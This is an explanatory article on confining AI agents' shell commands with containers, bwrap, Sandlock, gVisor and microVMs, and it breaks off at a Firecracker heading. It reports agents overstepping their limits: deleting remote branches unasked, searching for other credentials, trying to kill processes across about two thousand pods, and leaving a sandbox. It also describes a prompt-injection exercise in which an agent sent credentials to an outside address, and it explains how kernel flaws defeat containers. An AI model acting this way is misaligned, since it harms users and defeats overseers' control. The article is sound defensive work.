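# Container and microVM isolation for AI agent tool execution

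## What is untrusted agent code, and what must it be kept away from?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading a file, querying a database or running a shell command. Many agents also write short programs and run them within seconds, before anyone has read the code. Container and microVM isolation confines that code to limit the damage a bad command can do. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the machine but shares its operating system kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Both techniques are older than AI agents, and hosting companies have long used them to run different customers' programs on the same hardware.

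A tool call is a request by the model for the agent's software to run something. The agent harness is the program around the model that receives tool calls, runs them and returns the results. The host is the machine and operating system where this happens. An isolator is a separate program or service, such as docker, podman or bwrap, that runs code inside a restricted environment (a sandbox). A launcher is the component that turns one tool call into one invocation of an isolator.

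### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The model cannot run the test itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process in *How tool use works*. The model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, here a shell tool and the text of a command. The harness extracts the arguments, runs the operation and puts the output into its next message to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, but the harness runs shell commands on the developer's machine.

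The harness starts a shell and passes it the model's command. The command runs as an ordinary process under the developer's user account, because the harness runs under that account. To open a file or connect to a server, the process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel checks each request against the account's permissions and allows whatever the developer may do. It has no record that a model wrote the command. Any program the command starts inherits the same account, so if a test runner loads a downloaded package, that package also runs with the developer's rights.

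The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documents this unprotected case in its open-source testing framework, Inspect. AISI's *Sandboxing* lists a sandbox type named "local", which users select through the same setting as the real sandboxes. It describes this type as "no sandbox", and commands run with it always run as the current user.

Isolation belongs between the harness and the shell. The launcher calls an isolator, which starts the command with fewer rights than the user has. Any processes the command starts inherit the same limits. *Sandbox*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, notes that this includes package managers and test runners. Only commands started through the isolator are protected, however. In Inspect, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the commands it passes to the sandbox interface run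 in the container. A custom tool that opens its own network connection therefore does so from outside the container, even if the container has no network access.

### Three reasons to distrust the code

Developers ran code they had not read long before agents existed, as they usually do when they install a package. With an agent, a model also chooses the commands, and many run without anyone watching closely. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic sorts the resulting risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attacks.

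Misuse can be careless or malicious. A user may tell the agent to bypass an irritating check or to run a destructive command the user does not understand. When a company offers an agent to the public, its users are strangers, and the problem is much the same as for any service that lets customers run programs.

The model can also do harm that nobody requested. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. After a vague request to "clean up old branches", an agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Another agent, told to cancel a user's job, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. A third met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, in which the model misjudges what an action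 will affect, from overeager behaviour, in which it takes more initiative than the user would approve. It treats a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, as a separate threat that it does not currently see in practice. More capable models do not clearly reduce the problem. Anthropic reports that its stronger models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task.

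Prompt injection is the main form of outside attack specific to agents. An agent reads web pages, project files and command output as it works, and all of this enters the model's context alongside the user's instructions, so a sentence planted in a file can influence the agent's next command. The University of Cambridge's provisional guide for its engineers, *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, says there is no reliable way to guarantee that this will never happen. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in its threat model. It compares the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, who may fall for a phishing message at any time, and the tools to the system calls through which that user reaches anything of value. An operating system has to stay secure whatever its users do, and the paper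 requires the same of the software around a model.

Newer test results look more encouraging. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models working under an automated check of their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under a comparable check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. The developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a disaster from insecure coding agents, called these "big claims" and wrote that he would love to believe them. The results call for caution because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks, and because the attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a real attacker would tune them against the model in use. Repeated attempts can also raise the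 success rate. On a different benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time at the first attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

The three sources can also overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that resembled routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. An attacker had written the instruction, but the user submitted it, so a safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic work in such a case. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents them from leaking from it, regardless of who is at fault.

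### What needs protection

The damage a command can do depends on what it can reach. According to the Cambridge guide, an engineer's machine usually has cloud credentials, SSH keys for logging in to other computers, access tokens for code repositories and access to production systems.

Files need separate protection against reading and writing. A command that can read the home directory can copy private documents, and one that can write there can change what later programs do. Inspect's Docker sandboxes refuse write access to host directories by default because an agent that could rewrite the sandbox's configuration file could give a later run more privileges than the operator intended. Credentials are often stored as files, and a thief can use a stolen key from anywhere, even after the sandbox is deleted, because deleting the sandbox does not revoke the key.

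Network access lets data out of the sandbox and malicious programs in. Anthropic argued in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent with open network access can send out SSH keys, and one with open file access can get around the sandbox and regain network access. Even when egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox, is blocked, an agent may still be able to identify who runs it. AISI researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an environment with no external access except through internal proxies to language models. The agent still worked out the organisation's name, the operator's full name and part of the cloud infrastructure, partly from domain names left in network settings and certificates.

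Machine resources are easier to overlook, because a command can exhaust them without hostile intent. An infinite loop can take all the memory or processor time on a computer. AISI's sample configuration limits a container to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. Inspect by default keeps only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output, because a runaway command could otherwise hang the whole evaluation.

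Agent code on shared machines also puts other people's work at risk. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its containers. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check caught the commands before they took effect. The agent's account already had the access it needed, so this didn't require an outsider to break in.

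Untrusted code must also be kept from taking control of the host kernel, because the other protections depend on it. The kernel enforces file permissions, separates processes and applies memory limits, and code that controls it can bypass all three. Any system call that sandboxed code makes to the host kernel could trigger a flaw in it. Containers and microVMs differ mainly in how much of the host kernel the code can reach.

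### Why approval by a person is not enough

Claude Code at first required the user to approve each write, shell command and network request. Anthropic's telemetry showed that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and the company says people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking, and reports that permission prompts fell by 84%.

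Anthropic reported both figures itself, and its posts don't give the number of prompts behind them or the period they cover. The 84% first appeared in October 2025 as a result from Anthropic's "internal usage", but its later post omits that qualification. The figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. The 93% is also ambiguous, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

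In August 2026, Anthropic published a newer approval rate of 97% and an experiment that measured attention more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the fatigue explanation. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was making the case for a product change, so the 13.6% figure may well understate the care an engineer takes with a live database. Anthropic also found that users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

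Even an attentive reviewer sees only the text of a command, and a command that runs a test suite looks the same whether or not it loads a malicious package. An automated reviewer does better than a tired person but still misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but it let through 17% of an earlier set of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic describes the classifier as a layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

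A limit enforced by the operating system applies as strictly to the five-hundredth command as to the first, and to every program a command starts. OpenAI accordingly separates the sandbox from the approval policy in Codex. The sandbox sets what commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask to go further. The person then has fewer decisions to make, and those that remain matter more. Anthropic acknowledges that someone has to configure each new capability, and that a task that needs the network or the host may not run inside the sandbox at all. Confinement also doesn't show that the agent's work is correct, and the Cambridge guide still requires a person to review the code before it is merged into the main project.

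### Tooling, host and network isolation

AISI released a set of sandboxing plugins for Inspect in August 2025. In the accompanying post, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, it classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code at all. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host system or compromising it. Network isolation controls how the model interacts with external systems, including the internet.

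The scheme is useful because a setup can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, a virtual machine with unrestricted internet access has good host isolation but no network isolation. Code inside it will struggle to reach the host's files but can send out anything copied into the machine. To protect a key, an operator can keep it on the host, restrict the addresses the sandbox can send it to, or hide it behind a tool that performs a single operation. Credentials don't fit under a single axis because each of these measures belongs to a different one.

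AISI wrote the guidance for people who test models. Its main worry at the time was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure, although some of its tests deliberately measure whether a model can escape. A tester can withhold tools that a test does not need. A coding assistant's tools are harder to restrict because its job is to run commands, so containing it depends mostly on host and network isolation.

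### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Researchers also use the word "sandbox" for environments that need not confine any code. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes environments that combine isolation with simulation, supervision and evidence capture to evaluate AI systems. In some simulated environments, a second language model stands in for the tools. When the agent issues a command to delete a directory, the second model writes the reply that a real shell might have given, and no command runs.

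Imitating tool output is a safe and inexpensive way to find out what an agent would attempt. But there is no process to confine, so the test can't show how strong any boundary is, and the imitated output may differ from what a real system would return. If a developer later connects the same agent to a real shell, its commands run with the full rights of the user's account unless an isolator removes some of those rights.

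## How do docker, podman and bwrap confine a process?

To create a container, a program starts an ordinary Linux process and uses several separate kernel features to limit what the process can see, use and request from the kernel. Docker, podman and bwrap all rely on these features but enable different ones by default, so the protection around a tool call depends on which of the three is used and with what options.

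Setting up a container takes privileges that the untrusted command must not have, so the tool finishes the setup before it starts the command. It gives the process its own view of the system, replaces its root directory, sets any limits on memory and processor time, gives up most or all of root's powers and installs any filter on system calls.

### Namespaces and the root directory

A namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource. A process in a new mount namespace has its own list of mounted filesystems, but that list starts as a copy of the host's, so the namespace alone doesn't hide any files. Docker, podman or bwrap also has to build a new directory tree, make it the root and detach the old one. Paths such as /home then lead into the new tree, and files left out of it, such as the developer's SSH keys, have no path.

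Docker and podman build the process's filesystem from an image, a packaged set of the files a program needs, and add a writable layer on top. Bwrap has no images. According to its current manual page, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts with an empty in-memory filesystem, and the caller names each host directory that should appear there, read-only or writable.

Anything the operator mounts from the host weakens this protection. An agent needs the project's files, so the operator usually mounts the project directory with write access, and a command can then delete it or alter scripts that the developer will run later. Sockets need more care than files because they connect to other programs, and a program outside the sandbox may use its own full rights to carry out requests it receives from inside. Debian's *Bubblewrap*, a copy of the README for the project behind bwrap, warns that code in the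 sandbox can potentially use anything mounted there to gain privileges.

A process namespace has its own process numbers, and code inside it cannot see or signal processes outside. This stops an agent from accidentally killing someone else's job on the same machine, but not from using valid credentials to cancel a job on another machine.

A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, so processes inside can reach only each other over the network until someone adds an outside connection. Docker and podman add one by default because most containers need to download something. A default container therefore has its own ports and interfaces, separate from the host's, but code inside it can still send data out. Two smaller namespaces isolate the hostname and the shared memory through which processes exchange data.

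Some kernel resources have no namespace. Docker's documentation lists two, the system clock and the keyring where the kernel stores keys for programs. The system-call filter described below has to protect both.

### A user-namespace mapping with numbers

Linux identifies users by number, and root is user 0. A user namespace translates between the numbers inside a container and the numbers on the host. Suppose a developer has number 1000, and the administrator has reserved the 65,536 numbers from 100000 to 165535 for her containers. When she starts a container with podman, without root rights, the usual mapping has two lines:

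| First number inside | First number on the host | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100000 | 65,536 |

To translate a number, the kernel finds the line whose range includes it, subtracts the first inside number on that line, and adds the first host number. User 0 inside becomes 1000 + (0 − 0) = 1000, the developer. User 33, which web servers use in many images, becomes 100000 + (33 − 1) = 100032, a number with no account and no files elsewhere on the host.

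Suppose she mounts the host's /etc directory into the container by mistake, and a command running as the container's root tries to read the file of password hashes. That file belongs to host user 0, which neither line of the mapping includes. The kernel checks the request as user 1000 and denies it. The container's root can still install packages inside the container, because it owns the files there. It also has some of root's powers, but only over resources that belong to its namespace. For example, it can change the owner of the container's files, but not of a file that belongs to the host's root.

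This mapping is weak on a workstation because user 0 inside the container is the developer's own user outside it. A process that escapes can read her SSH keys and everything else in her home directory. An administrator can map user 0 to user 100000 instead, which leaves an escaped process without her permissions on those files. But files that user 0 in the container writes to a mounted project directory then also belong to user 100000, and she cannot edit them without extra steps. No mapping protects against code that controls the kernel, because the kernel translates the user IDs.

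Docker creates no user namespace by default, so root in the container is also user 0 on the host. Only the other restrictions keep it from acting as root there.

### Resource limits

Namespaces limit what a process can see, but not how much memory or processor time it can use. A cgroup limits both for a group of processes, as well as the number of processes in the group. When the group reaches its memory limit and the kernel can free no more, the kernel kills a process in the group. A group that exceeds its share of processor time has to wait, and one that reaches its process limit cannot start another process. These limits prevent an infinite loop or a program that keeps copying itself from using up the machine's resources.

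Docker doesn't limit memory, processor time or the number of processes by default, so the caller has to set any limits. Podman allows at most 2,048 processes by default where the host supports that limit, but it doesn't limit memory or processor time. Cgroups can't limit disk space, so a command can fill the disk that holds a mounted directory.

A product built on containers can prevent its operator from setting these limits. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested Daytona, which runs AI-generated code in containers. Its operator could not set a process limit without changing Daytona's source code, although the kernel and Docker both support one.

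### Removing root's powers

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 units called capabilities. One allows a process to set the clock, another to load code into the kernel, another to reboot the machine. CAP_SYS_ADMIN is much broader and covers mounting filesystems and many other administrative tasks. By default, Docker leaves a container's root 14 capabilities, podman leaves 11, and bwrap leaves none. Docker and podman keep some because package installers need to change file ownership and switch users.

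Dropping capabilities removes only the extra rights that root has beyond those of an ordinary user. A process with no capabilities can still read and change any file that its user ID permits, so dropping them does little to protect a developer's files from a command that runs under her user ID with her home directory mounted.

A process could also regain powers by running a program that grants them. The sudo file, for example, has its setuid bit set, so the kernel runs it with the rights of its owner, root. The no_new_privs flag makes the kernel ignore setuid bits for a process and all its descendants, and no process can clear the flag once it is set. Bwrap always sets it, but docker and podman do so only if the caller asks. By default, then, an ordinary user inside a docker or podman container may be able to become the container's root, though with no more capabilities than docker or podman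 allowed the container.

### Filtering system calls

A seccomp filter examines each system call before the kernel carries it out. It can compare the call's number and simple numeric arguments with a list, but it cannot read text in the process's memory, such as a file name. It can therefore stop a process from opening files altogether, but mounts and permissions have to control which files the process can open.

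Docker's default filter allows only the system calls on its list, and any other call fails with a permission error. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective" and says it blocks "around 44 system calls out of 300+". Wan and colleagues quoted the phrase in a 2017 paper on container sandboxes, so it is at least that old. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked it against Docker 29.5.2 and judged that it still holds. They counted 361 calls that the filter allows unconditionally, and 426 names in total including calls allowed only under certain conditions.

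The old and new figures cannot come from the same total, since 361 allowed calls and 44 blocked ones make more than 400. Linux has added calls since 2017, and the profile also lists names that exist only on some processors. Docker's table of significant blocked calls has 55 entries, but the filter blocks a few of them only when they are made with certain arguments. The number of allowed calls is more useful to a defender, because untrusted code can reach the host kernel through those calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded only 62 different calls from a container that repeatedly ran a small Python data-analysis job. The filter allows about 300 more because one profile has to suit every image.

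Many system calls that the seccomp filter blocks also require a capability that the container lacks. Mounting a filesystem, for example, needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN and is absent from the filter's allowlist. This overlap keeps one mistake from removing both barriers. Creating a user namespace needs no capability, however, so the filter is the main barrier to it in a default Docker container. Because the filter blocks this step, bwrap often fails to start inside a Docker container.

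A filter can also block access to a faulty part of the kernel. A flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface (CVE-2026-31431) could let code in a container raise its privileges. After its discovery, Docker changed its default profile to block the sockets that give access to this interface. The change protects only hosts that run the updated Docker with its default profile, and the filter still allows system calls that reach unreported flaws.

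### Security modules

AppArmor and SELinux are kernel security modules that apply further rules after the ordinary permission checks. AppArmor attaches a profile to a program that lists what the program may do. SELinux labels processes and files, then checks whether a process with one label may access a file with another. These rules also apply to root, so a module can stop a privileged process from changing a sensitive kernel setting even if an operator mounted the file that controls it by mistake.

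Docker applies an AppArmor profile to its containers on hosts that use AppArmor. On Fedora and related systems, podman containers usually run under SELinux. These profiles have to suit almost any program, so they protect the host's sensitive files but barely restrict what a container does with its own files. Bwrap can apply an SELinux label if the caller supplies one.

A module also protects only the processes that have been assigned a profile. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran five sandbox products on an Ubuntu Linux machine with AppArmor enabled and found that none of the five programs doing the isolation had a profile attached. The modules are also kernel code and have flaws of their own. Ubuntu has issued kernel updates for AppArmor flaws that could theoretically help code escape from a container, though nobody had demonstrated such an escape at the time.

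### The shared kernel

The host kernel enforces every restriction described so far, so code that takes control of the kernel through a flaw reachable from one of the 361 allowed system calls can lift them all. Each layer reduces the chance that code reaches such a flaw, but none contains the damage once the kernel is compromised. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that these layers are a container's only isolation, whereas a virtual machine adds them to a separate boundary.

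Measurements of a Daytona container show how much it shares with its host. Both had kernel version 6.8.0-100-generic. Ten of 28 checks for information about the host revealed something, including the processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers. This may overstate what an ordinary container reveals, because Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off the default seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile. The kernel versions would match even without privileged mode, because containers use the host's kernel.

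Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger can also be triggered inside such a container. This is true of the privileged container they tested, but a default container's filter blocks some of the system calls involved. In both cases, as they note, a newer image doesn't change the kernel, so only a host update fixes the flaw. They also caution that the number of reachable system calls limits how much kernel code an attacker can try to exploit, but doesn't measure how many flaws that code contains.

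The risk of sharing the host's kernel depends on the code being run. A container with sensible mounts and limits works well against an agent that deletes the wrong directory or starts too many processes, because neither mistake attacks the kernel. But a malicious package can carry a kernel exploit, and then the host's defence depends on whether its administrator has installed the latest updates.

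### What each tool does by default

The docker command sends a request to a daemon, a background service that usually runs as root. The daemon then has an OCI runtime, a low-level program such as runc, create the container from a standard specification. A user who may send requests to the daemon can therefore have it act as root. Bubblewrap's maintainers call tools of this kind unsuitable for unprivileged users, because turning such access into a root shell on the host is "trivial". An agent harness that starts docker containers has the same access, so the operator has to protect the harness as carefully as the containers.

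Docker also has a rootless mode, in which the daemon runs as an ordinary user inside a user namespace. The host must permit user namespaces and reserve a range of user IDs like the one in the example above. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) nevertheless calls the root daemon the common deployment.

Podman accepts most of the same commands and images as docker but needs no daemon. The podman command starts the OCI runtime directly, and the container runs as the user who ran it. Developers commonly use podman rootless, with the mapping shown earlier, so nothing in the setup has root privileges on the host. A flaw in podman then exposes one user's account instead of the whole machine. If root starts podman, this advantage disappears, and podman, like docker, creates no user namespace by default.

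Bwrap creates namespaces for a single command and removes them when the last process exits. Flatpak, which distributes Linux desktop applications, runs each one inside bwrap. The table lists the defaults for docker, rootless podman and bwrap.

| | Docker | Podman (rootless) | Bwrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The image and a writable layer; host directories only on request | The same | An empty root; only the host paths that the caller names |
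| Network | Own namespace, with outgoing access through the host | Own namespace, with outgoing access through a relay program | The host's network; none if the caller asks for a new namespace |
| Users | Root inside is root on the host, unless the image sets another user | Root inside is the calling user | The calling user |
| Seccomp | Default allowlist | Default allowlist | None unless the caller supplies a filter |
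| Resource limits | None | 2,048 processes; no limit on memory or processor time | None, and no option to set them |
| Required privileges | Access to a daemon that usually runs as root | User namespaces and a reserved range of user numbers | User namespaces, or a bwrap program installed with root's rights |

Bwrap's column looks strong in the first row but weak in the rows for network, seccomp and resource limits. Bwrap exposes only the host files that the caller names, leaves no capabilities, and runs without a privileged service. But the network stays open, no seccomp filter applies, and memory use has no limit unless another program sets one. Bwrap can limit the size of a temporary filesystem and give a process its own view of the cgroup tree, but neither option caps the process's memory use.

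The maintainers of bwrap describe it as a tool for constructing sandboxes and say the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed". Their README contains a short sample command, which they call incomplete. It mounts the host's programs read-only, creates a process namespace and starts a shell. That shell cannot access the home directory, but it has full network access. Because bwrap clears environment variables only on request, the shell also inherits the caller's variables, which often contain access tokens on a developer's machine.

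A sandboxed program that shares the user's terminal may be able to send it keystrokes, which the user's shell would then run as commands outside the sandbox. According to the README, callers should start a new terminal session or filter the system call involved. A caller who copies a bwrap command from a web page without knowing this can end up with a sandbox that hides files but still lets the program run commands outside it.

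Bwrap fails closed in its essential steps. If it cannot create the namespaces, change the root directory or drop capabilities, it stops with an error and doesn't run the command. Many users on recent Ubuntu systems get this error the first time they run bwrap.

### Ubuntu's restriction on bwrap

Creating a mount or network namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which an ordinary user normally lacks. The user can get around this by first creating a user namespace, because its creator holds every capability inside it. According to Debian, bwrap can run as an ordinary program where the kernel lets unprivileged users create user namespaces, but must be installed setuid root elsewhere.

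The first way puts the whole system at more risk, because code that is root inside a user namespace can call parts of the kernel that Linux otherwise reserves for the real root, and those parts have had less exposure to hostile callers. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) cites a Google report in which 44% of the observed kernel exploits needed such a namespace. The exploits were entries to a reward programme, so the percentage doesn't describe attacks in general, but it suggests that restricting these namespaces would hinder many exploits. Distributions could already turn the namespaces off entirely, but doing so broke browsers, container tools and desktop software that use them for their own protection.

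Canonical lets a program use an unprivileged user namespace only if the program has an AppArmor profile that grants the permission. This rule was optional in Ubuntu 23.10 and became the default in Ubuntu 24.04. Canonical supplied profiles for programs with a known need, including Firefox and podman, but held back the one for bwrap. Garcia explains in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that bwrap can launch any program in a new user namespace and that Ubuntu Desktop installs it by default. If bwrap had a permissive profile, malicious code could get around the rule by starting itself through bwrap.

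*Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* (2024) records two typical error messages, one about setting up the loopback device and one that reads "setting up uid map: Permission denied". The uid map is the translation table described above, which AppArmor has prevented bwrap from writing. A file of a few lines fixes this by giving bwrap permission to create user namespaces and otherwise leaving it unrestricted. Adding the file requires administrator rights. According to a reply archived on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug-tracking site, this is deliberate, because exploit code could otherwise grant itself the permission.

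Claude Code runs shell commands in bwrap on Linux, and Anthropic still tells users of Ubuntu 24.04 and later to add a profile for bwrap. Anthropic notes that the profile doesn't apply to the commands inside the sandbox. That is reassuring about the agent's commands, but it doesn't answer Garcia's objection, because any other program on the machine can also start bwrap.

Adding the profile lets bwrap confine the agent's commands, but it also lets every program on the machine reach kernel code that Ubuntu had blocked off. Without the profile, the agent's commands run unconfined or do not run at all. A server that never uses bwrap gains nothing from the profile, but on a workstation where an agent runs unreviewed commands all day, adding it is probably the better choice, because an unconfined command can steal credentials without any kernel flaw.

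Two measures reduce the risk. A bwrap option stops sandboxed code from creating further user namespaces, which removes one route to the sensitive kernel code for the commands most in need of confinement. Ubuntu's developers have also written a narrower profile that lets bwrap do its setup but gives the programs it launches no privileges inside the namespace. In July 2024 the profile was moved from the default AppArmor package to a separate package of optional profiles (Garcia, 2024), so administrators have to know it exists to use it.

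Installing bwrap setuid root avoids the need for unprivileged user namespaces, but bwrap then has root privileges during setup, when a mistake can do the most harm. Ubuntu's *USN-8288-1* (May 2026) announced a fix for a flaw in this mode that could let a local attacker bypass the sandbox's restrictions.

In Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, Canonical acknowledges that the security company Qualys found three ways around the rule, but argues that imperfect protection is better than none. In Linux Containers' *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a forum poster complains that a related setting breaks nearly every container manager that relies on user namespaces and its own AppArmor rules. Canonical's own container manager, LXD, switches that setting off when it starts, so a machine running LXD may lack protection its administrator believes it has.

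### Sandlock

Sandlock, an open-source program that Wang and Zheng presented in 2026, works without containers or user namespaces. They designed it for coding agents, which may run dozens of short commands a minute on a developer's own machine. They considered an image, a daemon and a new set of namespaces excessive for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

The design separates rules known in advance from decisions that depend on what the program does. Landlock, a kernel feature that lets an unprivileged process restrict itself, enforces the fixed rules about which directories the command may read or write and which TCP ports it may use. A seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls outright. For the remaining decisions, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

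When a command in the sandbox asks to connect to a server, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If the supervisor checked the original address and let the call continue, another thread in the sandbox could change the address between the check and the connection. The supervisor can also hold back the command's file changes until the harness accepts or discards them, and it can withdraw network access partway through a task. An agent could then download packages with network access and run the tests without it.

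On one AMD workstation, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, which accounted for about 5 of them. Docker took about a quarter of a second, roughly 44 times as long. At 30 commands a minute, starting containers would take about eight seconds of each minute. The Redis database ran at almost the same speed under Sandlock as without it, and at about 76% of that speed under Docker. Docker was faster on small network messages, with a round trip of 19 microseconds, compared with 55 when Sandlock's supervisor checked each message. Both delays are negligible next to a call to a language model.

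The start-up comparison favours Sandlock more than ordinary use would, because a harness can start one container and run many commands in it. Bwrap is also closer to Sandlock in start-up time than Docker is. Wang and Zheng list about 30 milliseconds for bwrap in a comparison table, but they describe benchmarking only Docker, Sandlock and the bare machine. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock, and the two call their evaluation preliminary. In ten tests, Sandlock allowed and denied what its rules specified, including file reads, connections and memory use, but none of the tests was an attempt to break out.

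Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and does not start on an older kernel, rather than running with weaker rules. It would not have run on the machine that Andronchik and Lokhmakov used in the same year, which had version 6.8. The supervisor enforces the memory limit by counting the address space a program requests, but this count does not include some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that cgroups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory. To apply rules to individual web addresses over an encrypted connection, the operator has to make the sandboxed program trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

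The sandboxed command still runs on the host's kernel, as it would in a container, and Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to defend against kernel flaws. They recommend a microVM for services that run code from many customers who may attack one another.

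## How do microVMs and user-space kernels differ from containers?

Code in a container sends its system calls straight to the host kernel. MicroVMs and user-space kernels put a second kernel between the code and the host kernel. In a microVM, the second kernel is an ordinary Linux kernel running on virtual hardware. In gVisor, a sandbox from Google, the second kernel is a user-space program that reimplements Linux's system calls.

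Kernel versions show the difference. The Daytona container that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested reported its host's version, 6.8.0. On the same machine, E2B, a sandbox service that uses microVMs, reported 6.1.158, and gVisor reported "4.19.0-gvisor", a label for the kernel implemented in gVisor's own code.

### Hardware virtualisation

A processor runs programs with limited privileges and the kernel with full privileges. Virtualisation features such as Intel's VT-x add a guest mode with the same two privilege levels, so a guest kernel can manage its own programs at nearly full speed. When the guest kernel tries to reach outside the guest, for example to operate a device, the processor stops it and returns control to the host.

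The processor also keeps guest memory apart from host memory. If the host gives a virtual machine 512 MiB, the guest kernel has addresses from 0 to 512 MiB to divide among its programs. The processor then translates each address a second time, using tables that only the host can change. Address 100 MiB in the guest might map to address 8,292 MiB in the host's physical memory, but address 600 MiB has no entry, so trying to use it stops the guest. The host leaves its own kernel's memory out of those tables, so even code that controls the guest kernel has no address for it.

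On Linux, KVM, a part of the host kernel, runs the virtual processors and manages their memory. The virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary host process, emulates devices such as disks. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (Moebius, Pfandzelter and Bermbach, 2024) describes what happens when the guest accesses a device. KVM stops the virtual processor and passes control to the VMM, which carries out the operation in software and updates the device state that the guest can see. KVM then resumes the guest.

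MicroVMs avoid a tradeoff that containers face, in which a stricter seccomp filter protects the host kernel better but breaks more programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224 system calls, while a trivial program needs 15. A microVM's guest kernel can offer all of its system calls because the host treats that kernel as untrusted. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still needs a flaw in KVM or the VMM to reach the host.

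KVM and the VMM are large programs too. Agache and colleagues count about 120,000 lines of code in KVM and more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a long-established VMM that emulates over 40 devices. MicroVMs keep KVM and replace QEMU with a much smaller VMM.

Separate memory doesn't prevent every leak, because guests on one machine share its processor. Attacks such as Spectre infer another program's data from side effects like timing. Agache and colleagues say no single layer can stop them all. Amazon disables hyperthreading on its Firecracker servers, so two threads can't run on the same core at once.

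### One file write, three paths

Suppose an agent's test command writes its results to a file. In a container, the host kernel receives the system call, applies the seccomp filter, checks permissions, finds the file and writes the data to disk. The command therefore uses the host's system-call and filesystem code directly.

In gVisor, a process called the Sentry intercepts the command's system call and handles it as a kernel would. If the file is on the host, the Sentry reaches it through the Gofer, a separate process that controls access to the host's files. The host kernel still stores the data, but it receives requests from gVisor's processes instead of from the command.

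In a microVM, the guest kernel receives the call, checks permissions and finds the file in its own filesystem. Its disk driver then issues a request that contains only the data and a position on the virtual disk. KVM passes control to the VMM, which writes the data at the matching position in a disk image, an ordinary file on the host. With 512-byte sectors, a request to write to sector 10,000 becomes a write at byte 5,120,000 of that file.

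| Step | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the system call | Host kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
| Check permissions and find the file | Host kernel | Sentry, with the Gofer for host files | Guest kernel |
| Carry the request out of the sandbox | No such step | Sentry and Gofer | Guest disk driver, KVM, VMM |
| Store the data | Host kernel | Host kernel | Host kernel |

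The VMM never handles the file's name or permissions, so the guest can send the VMM only a few kinds of request. The agent harness can't open the file as an ordinary file, because it exists only inside the disk image. Mounting the image on the host to retrieve the file makes the host kernel interpret a filesystem that untrusted code has written, which gives up part of the protection. It is safer to have a program in the guest send the file out.

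### Firecracker

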